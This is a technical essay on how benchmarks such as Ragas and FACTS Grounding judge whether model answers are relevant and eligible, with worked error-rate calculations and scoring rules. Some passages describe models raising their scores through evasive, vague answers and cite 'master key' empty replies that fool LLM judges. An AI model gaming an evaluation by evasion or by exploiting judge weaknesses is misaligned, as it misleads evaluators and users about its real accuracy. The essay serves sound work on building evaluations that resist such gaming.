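Ragas, the toolkit whose faithfulness metric counts only supported claims, also has an answer-relevance metric. This is a graded score that looks like an eligibility check, and many evaluators already have it. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines a relevant answer as one that directly addresses the question in an appropriate way. The metric is meant to penalise incomplete or redundant answers and ignores whether the answer is true.

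It does this without asking a judge to rate anything. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. The software converts these questions and the user's original question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculates

AR = (1/N) × Σ cos(gᵢ, q),

where q is the embedding of the original question, gᵢ is the embedding of the i-th generated question and N is the number of generated questions, three by default. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.8.

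Ragas' documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. A model can reconstruct only questions about location from the answer "France is in western Europe". These questions differ from the original, so the answer scores lower than one that also names Paris.

The method handles evasive answers poorly, because they tend to repeat the question. From "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", a model would probably generate a question like "What affected the company's revenue in Q3?", which is very close to what the user asked. The full answer might lead to "How much did the plant closure and the price cut cost?", which is less similar. The evasive answer could well score higher on similarity alone.

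Ragas handles some of these cases with a rule that isn't in the formula. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of question answering over legal documents, reports that the code also has the model classify each answer as committal or noncommittal, and multiplies the score of noncommittal answers by 0. A copy of the prompt in GeneNetwork's code repository defines a noncommittal answer as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples.

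In the legal study, a carefully written prompt for GPT-4o-mini produced more faithful answers than a plain one but scored lower on answer relevance. When the researchers recalculated the scores for a set of questions about non-disclosure agreements without this rule's multiplier, both prompts got about 0.9. They concluded that the metric mainly reflects how often answers are noncommittal. The careful prompt had apparently also made the model more evasive, which the similarity score alone didn't show.

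The noncommittal flag is a yes-or-no label, but unlike with an eligibility label, the judge doesn't see the question, because the prompt in GeneNetwork's copy includes only the answer. "The auditors were unsure" sounds noncommittal, but it fully answers the question of whether the auditors had reached a view. Both examples in the prompt are open admissions of ignorance, so a model may not flag a confident sentence about "challenges", which would then keep its high similarity score.

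Implementations can also differ in how they combine several flags. AutoRAG-Research's reimplementation of *Response Relevancy* sets the score to 0 only if the model flags the answer every time it generates a question. If a model flags a certain vague answer 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, all three attempts would flag it only 34% of the time. A rule that needed just one flag would catch it 97% of the time.

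The score is also hard to turn into a pass mark. In Ragas' documentation, a correct, direct answer to "When was the first super bowl?" gets 0.917. Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, advise treating the score as a relative signal rather than an absolute measure. The five language models they tested averaged between 0.779 and 0.867 on it, although none scored above 0.380 for factual correctness. Cosines also depend on the embedding model, so a threshold set with one may not work with another. Ros and colleagues tested three embedding models for finding passages, and the one with the highest cosine for its top match found the right passage least often.

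The metric did outperform direct rating in its original test. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one to each of 50 questions. Ragas scored the answer that human annotators preferred higher 78% of the time. Agreement with the annotators was 52% when ChatGPT graded relevance from 0 to 10, and 40% when it picked the better answer. These results are from 2023 and a GPT-3.5 model, so they are weak evidence about current judges. *ARES* (2023) trained a separate judge to classify answer relevance, and reported accuracy 14.4 percentage points higher than Ragas' on average.

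### A narrower question

Ragas also has a tool that is closer to an eligibility check. Ragas' *Metrics* page lists AspectCritique, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on a criterion that the evaluator writes, and can repeat the judgement and take a majority vote. The evaluator still has to write the criterion. One that avoids the main problems with the FACTS prompt might read:

> List each piece of information the request asks for. The response is eligible if it gives at least one specific detail for every item on the list. Restating the request is not a detail. Ignore format, style, length and whether the details are true.

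The evasive revenue answer fails under this rule, and the partial and full answers pass. An answer with both reasons but no figures fails because it gives no detail about cost. The wind-energy response also fails, because "renewable and clean" covers the advantages but "some challenges" gives no specific disadvantage.

Under this rule, a response to a request for ten items fails if it misses one. An evaluator who finds this too harsh could require details for most of the items, or only for the main one. The rule also rejects a response that correctly reports that the document gives no cost figures, so justified abstentions need a separate rule. The evaluator has to test the wording against human labels before using it to disqualify responses.

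## Checking the judge against human labels

An evaluator can measure how often a judge model gets eligibility wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same responses. Jacovi and colleagues did this with 450 responses. Their results imply that the judge that caught the most ineligible responses found only 56 out of 150, and that at most 29 were caught by all three judges.

### Collecting the labels

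The labellers need the request, the response, the source document and a written definition of an eligible response. They need the document even if the judge won't see it, so they can spot omissions.

At least two people should label part of the set independently, since a judge is unlikely to match the labels more closely than the labellers match each other. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

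κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, sorted company executives' answers to analysts' questions into direct, intermediate and fully evasive. A second annotator relabelled 100 answers and agreed on 89. The three classes were equally common, so chance agreement was about one third and κ = (0.89 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.835.

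Ten of the eleven disagreements involved the intermediate class, and a pilot with five levels of evasiveness had a kappa below 0.5. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a dataset of US presidential interviews. Annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (κ = 0.97), but they agreed less on whether a reply was clear or ambivalent (κ = 0.65). People labelling eligibility will probably also disagree most about partial answers, so the evaluator should decide how to treat them before labelling starts.

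A random sample usually contains too few ineligible responses to measure precisely how often the judge misses them. If 5% of responses are ineligible, a random sample of 450 includes about 22, and a miss rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 150 ineligible responses, the margin is 8 points. The evaluator therefore has to add more ineligible responses. These shouldn't come from the responses the judge flagged, because that would leave out the ones it missed and make the judge look better than it is.

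Writing evasive answers by hand avoids that problem, but these answers may be easier to spot than the ones models produce. Planting omissions is also hard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed single facts from clinical notes to test whether judges would notice. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The thresholds they set on these edited notes also didn't carry over to notes from commercial products. At least some of the answers in the set should therefore come from the models the benchmark will score.

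The evaluator should also hold back some labelled responses while choosing a prompt, and measure the final error rates on those. Jacovi and colleagues report error rates on the same 450 responses they used to choose between prompts. They compared only two prompts per judge, so this probably lowered the reported error rates only slightly.

### Rebuilding the FACTS counts

Jacovi and colleagues publish rates for their eligibility judges and don't give the underlying counts, but it is possible to work them out. A judge's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on the two classes, weighted by the size of each class. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 62.67% on the class that the researchers call positive and 16.33% on the other, and the overall error rate was 31.78%. If p is the share of positive responses,

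31.78 = 62.67p + 16.33(1 − p),

so p is one third. That means 150 positive responses and 300 negative ones, and with these totals every published rate corresponds to a whole number of responses.

The paper doesn't say which class is positive, but it can be inferred from the published results that positive means ineligible. If it meant eligible, by analogy with the table for the grounding judges, where positive means accurate, the three judges would have rejected 63%, 74% and 81% of the eligible responses. At least 17% of the eligible responses would then have been rejected by all three judges (62.67 + 74.00 + 80.67 − 200), so even the consensus rule would disqualify at least 17% of eligible responses and 66% of ineligible ones. In the published results, disqualification lowers scores by only 1% to 5%.

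On that reading, these are the results for the prompts the researchers chose, which show the judge the request but not the document. The last row gives the results for a judge that never flags anything.

| Judge | Ineligible responses caught, of 150 | Miss rate | Eligible responses flagged, of 300 | False-flag rate | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 62.7% | 49 | 16.3% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
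| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 74.0% | 37 | 12.3% | 67.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 80.7% | 16 | 5.3% | 69.6% | 55.2% |
| Never flags | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

The miss rate is the share of truly ineligible responses that the judge passes, and the false-flag rate is the share of truly eligible ones that it rejects. An evaluator needs both, because a judge can reach 0% on either one by always giving the same verdict.

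Accuracy hides this because most of the responses are eligible. All three judges get between 67% and 70% of the labels right, but a judge that calls every response eligible would get 66.7%. GPT-4o has the highest accuracy of the three and also misses the most ineligible responses. The problem gets worse when ineligible responses are rarer. If only 5% of responses are ineligible, a judge that never flags any is 95% accurate.

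Macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight. The F1 score for the ineligible class is

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false flags + misses),

which for Claude is 112 / (112 + 49 + 94), or 43.9%. The same formula for the eligible class gives 77.8%, and macro-F1 is the mean of the two, 60.9%. A judge that never flags anything has an F1 of 0% on the ineligible class, so its macro-F1 is only 40%. A judge that flags a random third of this set would average about 50%. By that standard, GPT-4o's 55.2% is only a little better than guessing.

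These figures also have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for the share of ineligible responses caught is 30% to 45% for Claude and 14% to 26% for GPT-4o. Jacovi and colleagues describe the human labels only as "golden labels" and don't report how often annotators agreed, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes could be borderline cases that people would also disagree on.

### What the consensus rule can catch

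The panel disqualifies a response only when all three judges flag it, so it can't catch more ineligible responses than its most lenient judge. That judge, GPT-4o, flagged 29 of the 150 ineligible responses, so the panel caught at most 19% of them. The panel also wrongly flagged at most 16 of the 300 eligible responses, or 5%.

The panel would reach those ceilings only if Claude and Gemini flagged every response that GPT-4o flagged. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would flag only about 2% of the ineligible responses (0.373 × 0.26 × 0.193), which is 3 of the 150, and about 0.1% of the eligible ones. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the true figures are probably in between. Jacovi and colleagues don't publish the panel's combined error rates, which are the ones that apply to the leaderboard.

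A majority vote would be less cautious, but it could have caught at most 62 of the 150 responses, because a majority requires two flags per response and the three judges flagged these responses 124 times in total.

### A thousand responses

A third of the responses in the FACTS test set were ineligible, but the share is probably much lower in normal use. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, 50 of them ineligible, and the judges make errors at the same rates as before.

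| Who decides | Ineligible caught, of 50 | Eligible wrongly flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 19 | 155 | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 13 | 117 | 10% |
| GPT-4o alone | 10 | 51 | 16% |
| Consensus, if the errors overlap fully | 10 | 51 | 16% |
| Consensus, if the errors are independent | 1 | 1 | About half |

On the test set, 53% of Claude's flags were right. Here only 11% are, even though the judge is no worse, because there are now 19 eligible responses for every ineligible one. If Claude alone decided eligibility and every flagged response was otherwise accurate, the 155 false flags would lower the model's score by 15.5 points. The 50 ineligible responses can inflate the score by 5 points at most, so the check would distort it more than they do.

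This is a reason to use a cautious rule. Jacovi and colleagues say they use consensus because it keeps the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst responses. But under this rule, at least 40 of the 50 ineligible responses keep whatever credit they earned for being grounded, so a model that often gives evasive answers would lose little of its score.

A drop of 1% to 5% corresponds to roughly 10 to 50 accurate responses per 1,000, and there could be as many as 51 false flags. The published error rates therefore don't rule out that most of the disqualified responses were acceptable. Reading a hundred of them would show whether they were, and would take a day or two. Anyone who runs such a check should do this regularly, since it directly measures how many flags are correct. To measure the miss rate, people also have to label a sample of responses that passed.

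The share of ineligible responses also affects which judge and prompt score best. If only 5% of responses were ineligible and error rates stayed the same, GPT-4o would have the highest macro-F1 of the three judges, at 56.4%, and Claude's would fall from 60.9% to 53.1%. Every judge had a higher macro-F1 without the document on the test set, but at 5% ineligible every judge would score higher with it, because it led to fewer false flags. Including the document would raise Claude's score from 53.1% to 55.7% and GPT-4o's by less than half a point. An evaluator should therefore recalculate macro-F1 for the mix of responses expected in use before choosing a judge or a prompt.

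### What is known about the newer judges

The December 2025 version of the benchmark uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 for both checks. Cheng and colleagues validated the two models' grounding judgments against human labels on 320 responses. Macro-F1 was 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65.2% for GPT-5, compared with 53% to 60% for the three original judges using the original prompt.

Accuracy is also misleading for the grounding results. The published figures imply 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses, so a judge that called every response grounded would be 78.8% accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 80.9% accurate but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 75.9% accurate and caught 33, while GPT-5 was 71.6% accurate and caught 46. However, GPT-5 also wrongly rejected 69 grounded responses.

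Cheng and colleagues give no such table for eligibility, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the newer judges catch more evasive answers than the older ones. If the consensus rule still applies, two judges instead of three must now agree to disqualify an answer, which makes disqualification easier at the same error rates.

The closest comparison in the paper is the judge for FACTS Multimodal, which checks answers against a handwritten list of essential facts. It caught 82.6% of the answers that people found too incomplete but also rejected 35.8% of the ones that people accepted, for a macro-F1 of 72.3%. Its catch rate was much higher than that of any 2024 eligibility judge, but it had a list to work from.

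### Tests on evasive answers

Tests on people's evasive answers suggest that newer models are good at recognising when someone completely fails to answer. Ma and colleagues tested models on 1,000 earnings-call answers with human labels. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 of 84.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 84.4% and GPT-5.2 80.9%. All three had an F1 of about 91% on the fully evasive class.

That class includes explicit refusals and answers on another topic, which are easy to recognise. "The company faced challenges in Q3" would probably count as intermediate, a class for answers that give related context but sidestep the question. The three models scored only 76% to 79% on intermediate answers. Ma and colleagues also trained a small model of their own. When an analyst asked for a number and the executive listed specific actions without one, this model often labelled the answer direct, while the human annotators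 labelled it intermediate. An eligibility judge could make the same mistake with an answer that gives both reasons for the revenue fall but no costs.

The models also differed in strictness. On 3,645 answers that two models had labeled differently, Claude Opus 4.5 chose "direct" 53% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash chose "fully evasive" about 24% of the time, the most of the three. Replacing one judge in a panel can therefore change how many responses the panel disqualifies, even if the new judge is no less accurate.

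Results on political interviews are lower. Sage and Greco asked GPT-5.2 to name the evasion technique in each reply, without giving it examples, and converted its answers into three levels of clarity. Its macro-F1 was 0.63 on the public test set and 0.74 on the hidden one. In the same competition, Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (*CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026) reached 0.85 by combining two language models through repeated sampling, weighted voting and a correction step for ambiguous replies. How an evaluator uses the models evidently matters a lot.

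These tests all use people's spoken answers, and their classes are far more balanced than in a typical set of model responses. A third of the answers in Ma and colleagues' test set are fully evasive, while about 11% of analysts' questions get non-answers, according to earlier research they cite.

### Tests on incomplete answers

Judges do much worse when an otherwise good answer leaves something out. Fox and colleagues gave judges a transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note, either complete or with one fact removed. When they asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was faithful and complete, the judge flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones. Combining eight verdicts barely helped, raising the first figure to 42% and leaving the second at 32%.

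The same kinds of judge were good at finding statements that shouldn't have been there. Fox and colleagues compared the scores of each flawed note and its clean twin. Counting ties as half, judges across eight designs ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact. They think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. The result is unfavorable to their own work, since a judge they use in production was among those tested and scored 52% on omissions.

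Rewording the prompt mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes overall, whether or not they had omissions. Judges did better when the prompt had them list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note. One such prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. This supports giving an eligibility judge the document, provided the prompt has the judge use it to work out what a full answer would contain.

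DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found much the same with answers to patients' questions. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance. Their judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, and GPT-5 Mini did best. Adding worked examples and more detailed instructions raised the F1 of one Llama judge from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The judge flagged more answers without getting better at telling which ones were incomplete. (The same change did raise this model's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 with a simpler rating scale, so better prompts sometimes help.)

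One result from this study shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely only on F1 for the ineligible class. On a dataset where 34% of answers were incomplete, GPT-5 Mini caught nearly all of them using a checklist it had written itself. Its F1 was 0.51, among the highest on that dataset. But only 34% of its flags were right, which is what a judge would get by flagging everything, and its AUC was 0.50.

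Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge wanted advice about pre-eclampsia. An evaluator should read some of the judge's explanations as well as count its verdicts.

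These tasks are harder than most eligibility checks, because a missing drug interaction in a full page of advice is more difficult to notice than a one-sentence answer with no reasons. The studies are therefore more informative about partial answers than about the three evasive examples that Jacovi and colleagues print, but they are consistent with the FACTS results. When Claude was given the document, its catch rate fell from 37% to 26% and its false-flag rate from 16% to 9%. The document may simply have raised its threshold for flagging an answer. To tell whether a new prompt is better, an evaluator should compare catch rates at the same false-flag rate.

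A judge that has a reference answer can be too strict instead. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with official answers and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, sometimes because a correct answer was not specific enough, and wrongly passed 0.9%. It therefore rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted and passed about 3% of the ones they rejected.

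### Replies with no content

The labelled set should include some replies with no content, even though humans can label them easily. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested various judge models with "master key" responses, empty replies that can still get a judge to mark them correct. Those judges were assessing correctness, so their error rates don't carry over to eligibility, but the test is easy to repeat. Any eligibility judge that passes an empty reply needs a different prompt or a fixed rule that rejects such replies before they reach it.

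### Judges that favour their own answers

Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers. This self-preference averaged 3.23% in the grounding scores, and they don't report a figure for eligibility. More recent work suggests the tendency is widespread. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight, including those whose answers were among the weakest, favoured their own, placing them 1.22 positions closer to first on average than the other judges did.

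Averaging over several judges dilutes this bias in the grounding score, but under the consensus rule a single lenient judge is enough to keep a response eligible. If Claude marks its own evasive answers as eligible, they stay eligible even if Gemini and GPT-4o both mark them as ineligible. A model from a company with no judge on the panel doesn't get this advantage. The evaluator could leave out the judge that wrote the response, but then only two judges would have to agree, which makes disqualification more likely for that model. Bringing in a substitute keeps the number of judges at three.

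The bias is hard to measure from scores alone. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that a simple comparison can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Human labels help separate the two. The evaluator can use them to calculate each judge's miss rate and false-flag rate separately for its own model's responses and for other models' responses. If a judge misses 80% of its own model's ineligible responses and 60% of the others, and the responses are about equally hard to judge, the gap is evidence of bias.

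## Turning eligibility labels into a score

Once the judges have labelled every response, the evaluator still has to decide how many judges must flag a response before it counts as ineligible, and how an ineligible response affects the score.

### How many judges have to agree

A panel can disqualify a response when any judge flags it, when a majority do, or only when all of them do. Requiring more judges to agree reduces the number of eligible responses wrongly disqualified, but it also lets more ineligible ones through. The choice of rule matters less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

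The table applies the three rules to the error rates of the 2024 FACTS judges. "Overlap" means that the stricter judges flag everything the more lenient ones flag. "Independent" means that, for responses of the same true class, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

| Rule | Ineligible caught, overlap | Ineligible caught, independent | Eligible wrongly flagged, overlap | Eligible wrongly flagged, independent |
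|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge | 37% | 63% | 16% | 31% |
| Majority | 26% | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| All judges | 19% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

If the judges' errors overlap completely, the "any" rule does no better than Claude alone, and if their errors are independent, it wrongly flags almost a third of eligible responses. The consensus rule that FACTS Grounding uses is therefore necessary with judges this weak, even though it catches very few ineligible responses.

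With better judges, a different rule would be best. Suppose each of three judges catches 90% of ineligible responses, wrongly flags 2% of eligible ones, and errs independently of the others. The "any" rule then catches 99.9% and wrongly flags 5.9%. Requiring all three catches 73% and wrongly flags almost nothing. A majority vote catches 97% and wrongly flags 0.1%, which is clearly the best of the three. An evaluator shouldn't copy the consensus rule from FACTS without checking whether it suits their own judges. This is easy to check because the labelled test set already has every judge's verdict, so the evaluator can calculate the panel's error rates under each rule without more judge calls.

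Consensus has a practical advantage because the evaluator can stop as soon as one judge passes a response. If 5% of responses were ineligible, GPT-4o would flag only about 6% of all responses, so calling it first would cut the average from three calls per response to about 1.1 without changing the result. But most responses would then have only one verdict, so the evaluator couldn't measure agreement between judges or try a different rule later.

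Some tasks don't need a panel of judges. FACTS Parametric, a companion benchmark of short trivia questions, compares each answer with a reference answer and uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. Cheng and colleagues sample three grades per answer and average them. They also tried a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, which ranked the models in the same order. But matching a short answer to a reference is much easier than deciding whether a long one says enough. Sampling one judge three times also doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

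### One eligibility label, three grounding labels

FACTS Grounding combines its two kinds of label differently. The judges' eligibility verdicts produce one shared label per response, but their grounding verdicts stay separate until the end. With three judges and N responses,

adjusted score = (1/3N) × Σ eᵢ(gᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂ + gᵢ₃),

where gᵢⱼ is 1 if judge j finds response i fully grounded and 0 otherwise, and eᵢ is 0 if all three judges flag the response and 1 otherwise.

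Suppose all three judges label the evasive revenue answer as grounded. If Claude and Gemini give it "Major Issue(s)" but GPT-4o gives it "Minor Issue(s)", it stays eligible and gets full credit. If GPT-4o also gives it "Major Issue(s)", it scores zero. Changing one judge's grounding label, by contrast, raises or lowers an eligible response's score by only a third of a point.

An evaluator could instead apply each judge's eligibility verdict only to that judge's own grounding label. The revenue answer would then earn a third of a point in the first case. The score would depend less on the most lenient judge, but every false flag would lower it. At the 2024 error rates, false flags would remove about 11% of the credit a model earned on eligible responses.

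### Why ineligible responses should count as inaccurate

Jacovi and colleagues write that ineligible responses are "disqualified from factuality evaluation". On its own, that could mean removing them from the average, but the researchers go on to say that the final score treats them as inaccurate. The difference is large. Suppose a model writes 100 responses and, to keep things simple, a single judge labels them all correctly:

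| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Not grounded | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The unadjusted score is 80 / 100, or 80%. Counting ineligible responses as inaccurate gives 70 / 100, or 70%. Leaving them out gives 70 / 85, or 82%, which is higher than the score with no check for evasion.

Now suppose that the developer trains the model to be vague whenever it is unsure, and the 15 ungrounded answers turn into grounded but evasive ones:

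| Scoring rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No eligibility check | 80% | 95% |
| Leave ineligible responses out | 82% | 100% |
| Count ineligible responses as inaccurate | 70% | 70% |

The user gets the same 70 good answers in both cases. Only the last rule gives the same score in both.

Leaving out the ineligible responses raises the score here because only two thirds of them are grounded, compared with 82% of the eligible ones. If all 15 had been grounded, the unadjusted score would have been 85%, and leaving them out would have lowered it to 82%. The main problem is that a model can still improve its score by evading the requests it would otherwise get wrong.

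FACTS Parametric reports accuracy over all questions and over only those a model attempts. GPT-5 mini ranks 14th of 15 models on the first measure, with 16.0%, and seventh on the second, with 49.6%, because it attempted only about a third of the questions. The second measure helps readers judge how far to trust the answers a model does give, but reports should include the attempt rate beside it and shouldn't use it to rank models.

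Counting ineligible responses as inaccurate has a drawback too. An evasive answer and an invented one both score zero, although most users would rather read a vague sentence about revenue than a false explanation of it. If a guess has any chance of being right, a model will score higher on average by guessing than by being vague. Whether to treat an open refusal better than an evasive answer is a separate decision.

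### The 2024 scores before and after the check

Jacovi and colleagues published scores for nine models with and without disqualification. These models are long out of date, but the tables are still the clearest public record of how an eligibility check changes a leaderboard. The last column shows the drop divided by the unadjusted score, which is the share of a model's grounded responses that the panel disqualified.

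| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Drop in points | Grounded responses disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% | 2.9 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% | 2.7 | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% | 2.8 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% | 1.0 | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% | 74.2% | 1.1 | 1.5% |
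| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% | 71.0% | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| o1-mini | 62.5% | 62.0% | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% | 0.4 | 0.6% |

Only the top two models changed places. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental moved ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its adjusted score of 83.6% topped the leaderboard that Google DeepMind (2024) published at launch.

That change of leader means very little. The two models were 0.2 points apart before the check and 0.7 points apart after it, while each score has a 95% confidence interval of nearly 2 points either side. The intervals are about as wide as the choice of prompts alone would make them, so they don't seem to allow for mistakes by the judges. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie when both models answer the same prompts, but the detailed results also suggest the models are close. Three judges each scored the models on the public and private halves of the benchmark,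 giving six comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash won three and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental won the other three, both before and after disqualification. The check changed the margins slightly, but enough to reverse the order of the averages.

Jacovi and colleagues state that disqualification reduces the final score by 1% to 5%, but this doesn't match their tables. The average scores fall by 0.4 to 2.9 points, or 0.6% to 3.4% of the unadjusted score. The separate results for each judge and each half of the benchmark fall by 0.3 to 6.4 points. The averages are the better guide to what an evaluator can expect, and they mean that the check removed 4 to 29 accurate responses per 1,000.

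### What the drop measures

The drop from the unadjusted to the adjusted score counts only responses that were both grounded and ineligible, because ungrounded responses had already scored zero. The drop can therefore be smaller than the rate of evasion. In the 100-response example, 15 responses are ineligible but the score falls by only 10 points.

This makes the drop misleading when models differ in how well grounded their responses are. If the panel disqualifies 10% of each model's responses regardless of whether they are grounded, a model with an unadjusted score of 90% loses 9 points and a model with 50% loses 5. For o1-preview, the published averages are consistent with the panel disqualifying anywhere from 0.4% to 38% of responses.

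Dividing by the unadjusted score removes this distortion, and the differences remain. The panel disqualified 3.4% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's grounded responses and 0.6% of o1-preview's. The four models with the highest unadjusted scores all lost at least 2 points, and the other five lost at most 1.2. This pattern would be expected if the top four owed some of their advantage to saying less. But this is a sample of only nine models, and four of the five that lost little come from OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most lenient judge on the panel and could block any disqualification. Judges favouring their own company's models can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 1.5 Pro could also block disqualifications and the Gemini models still lost 2 points or more.

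The results also give an idea of how many flags were wrong. Based on the judges' error rates alone, the false-flag rate could be as high as 5%. But the panel flagged only 0.6% of o1-preview's grounded responses, so even if all those flags were wrong, its false-flag rate on them was at most about 0.6%. If the same rate applied to Gemini 1.5 Flash, about four fifths of the flags on its grounded responses were right. The rate may have been different for Gemini, since the judges could be more forgiving of one model's style than another's.

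An evaluator who knows a panel's error rates can estimate how many responses are really ineligible:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

On the labelled test set, the panel caught at most 19.3% of ineligible responses. The estimated share of Gemini 1.5 Flash's grounded responses that were ineligible is therefore (3.4 − 0.6) / (19.3 − 0.6), or about 15%, and it would be higher if the panel caught fewer. A model that lost 2.9 points could have given inadequate answers several times as often as that loss suggests. The estimate is rough, because Gemini 1.5 Flash's poor answers may have been easier to spot than those in the test set, in which case the true rate would be lower.

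### An odd result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the private half of the benchmark, where its score fell by 6.4 points with Gemini as the grounding judge, 6.0 with GPT-4o and only 1.2 with Claude. On the public half, its score fell by about 1 point with each judge.

All three judges share one eligibility label, so the panel must have disqualified the same responses for each judge. Across the 859 private prompts, Gemini had marked about 55 of the disqualified responses accurate, while Claude had marked only about 10 accurate. Claude had therefore already rejected at least 45 responses that Gemini accepted.

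Jacovi and colleagues don't discuss this. Some requests to the model may have failed and returned refusals or empty replies. If so, much of the model's apparent evasiveness came from a technical fault, not from how it answers questions. A grounding judge could mark such a reply accurate because it contains nothing to verify, or inaccurate because nothing in it is supported. Anyone with access to the responses could check for failed requests in an hour by reading them, and a gap this large between judges is a good reason to do so before publishing a score.

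### The December 2025 version

Google released the second version of the benchmark in December 2025 as part of a larger suite. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) calls it an extended benchmark, but according to Cheng and colleagues, only the judges and the wording of the grounding judges' prompt changed. The new version still averages the judges' grounding scores and counts ineligible responses as inaccurate.

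Cheng and colleagues don't give unadjusted scores or the share of responses that the judges found ineligible. They also don't explain how they combine the two judges' eligibility verdicts, but they write that they kept the same evaluation approach, which suggests that both judges still have to agree.

With two judges, a majority requires both to agree, so the only other voting rule is to disqualify a response when either judge flags it. If each judge caught 60% of ineligible responses and wrongly flagged 5% of eligible ones, with independent errors, requiring both flags would catch 36% of ineligible responses and wrongly disqualify 0.25% of eligible ones. Requiring only one flag would catch 84% but wrongly disqualify almost 10%, which could lower a well-grounded model's score by nearly 10 points.

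Some of the published results are hard to interpret without these figures. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and its successor GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. GPT-5.1 may have made many more unsupported claims, or it may have given shorter answers that the judges found inadequate. A developer would make the model more careful in the first case and more forthcoming in the second. The 36.2% score for o3 is ambiguous in the same way.

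The same paper shows how to avoid this. For FACTS Multimodal, the benchmark of questions about images, Cheng and colleagues report how often a model's answers cover the essential facts and how often they are free of contradictions, as well as how often they manage both:

| Model | Covers the essential facts | No contradictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 41.8% |

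GPT-5.1 contradicts the evidence less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its overall score is lower because it leaves out more. Readers can see this in the table, but they can't make the same comparison for the grounding test.

### Current scores

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, keeps the private prompts, tests the models and hosts the public leaderboard. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards.

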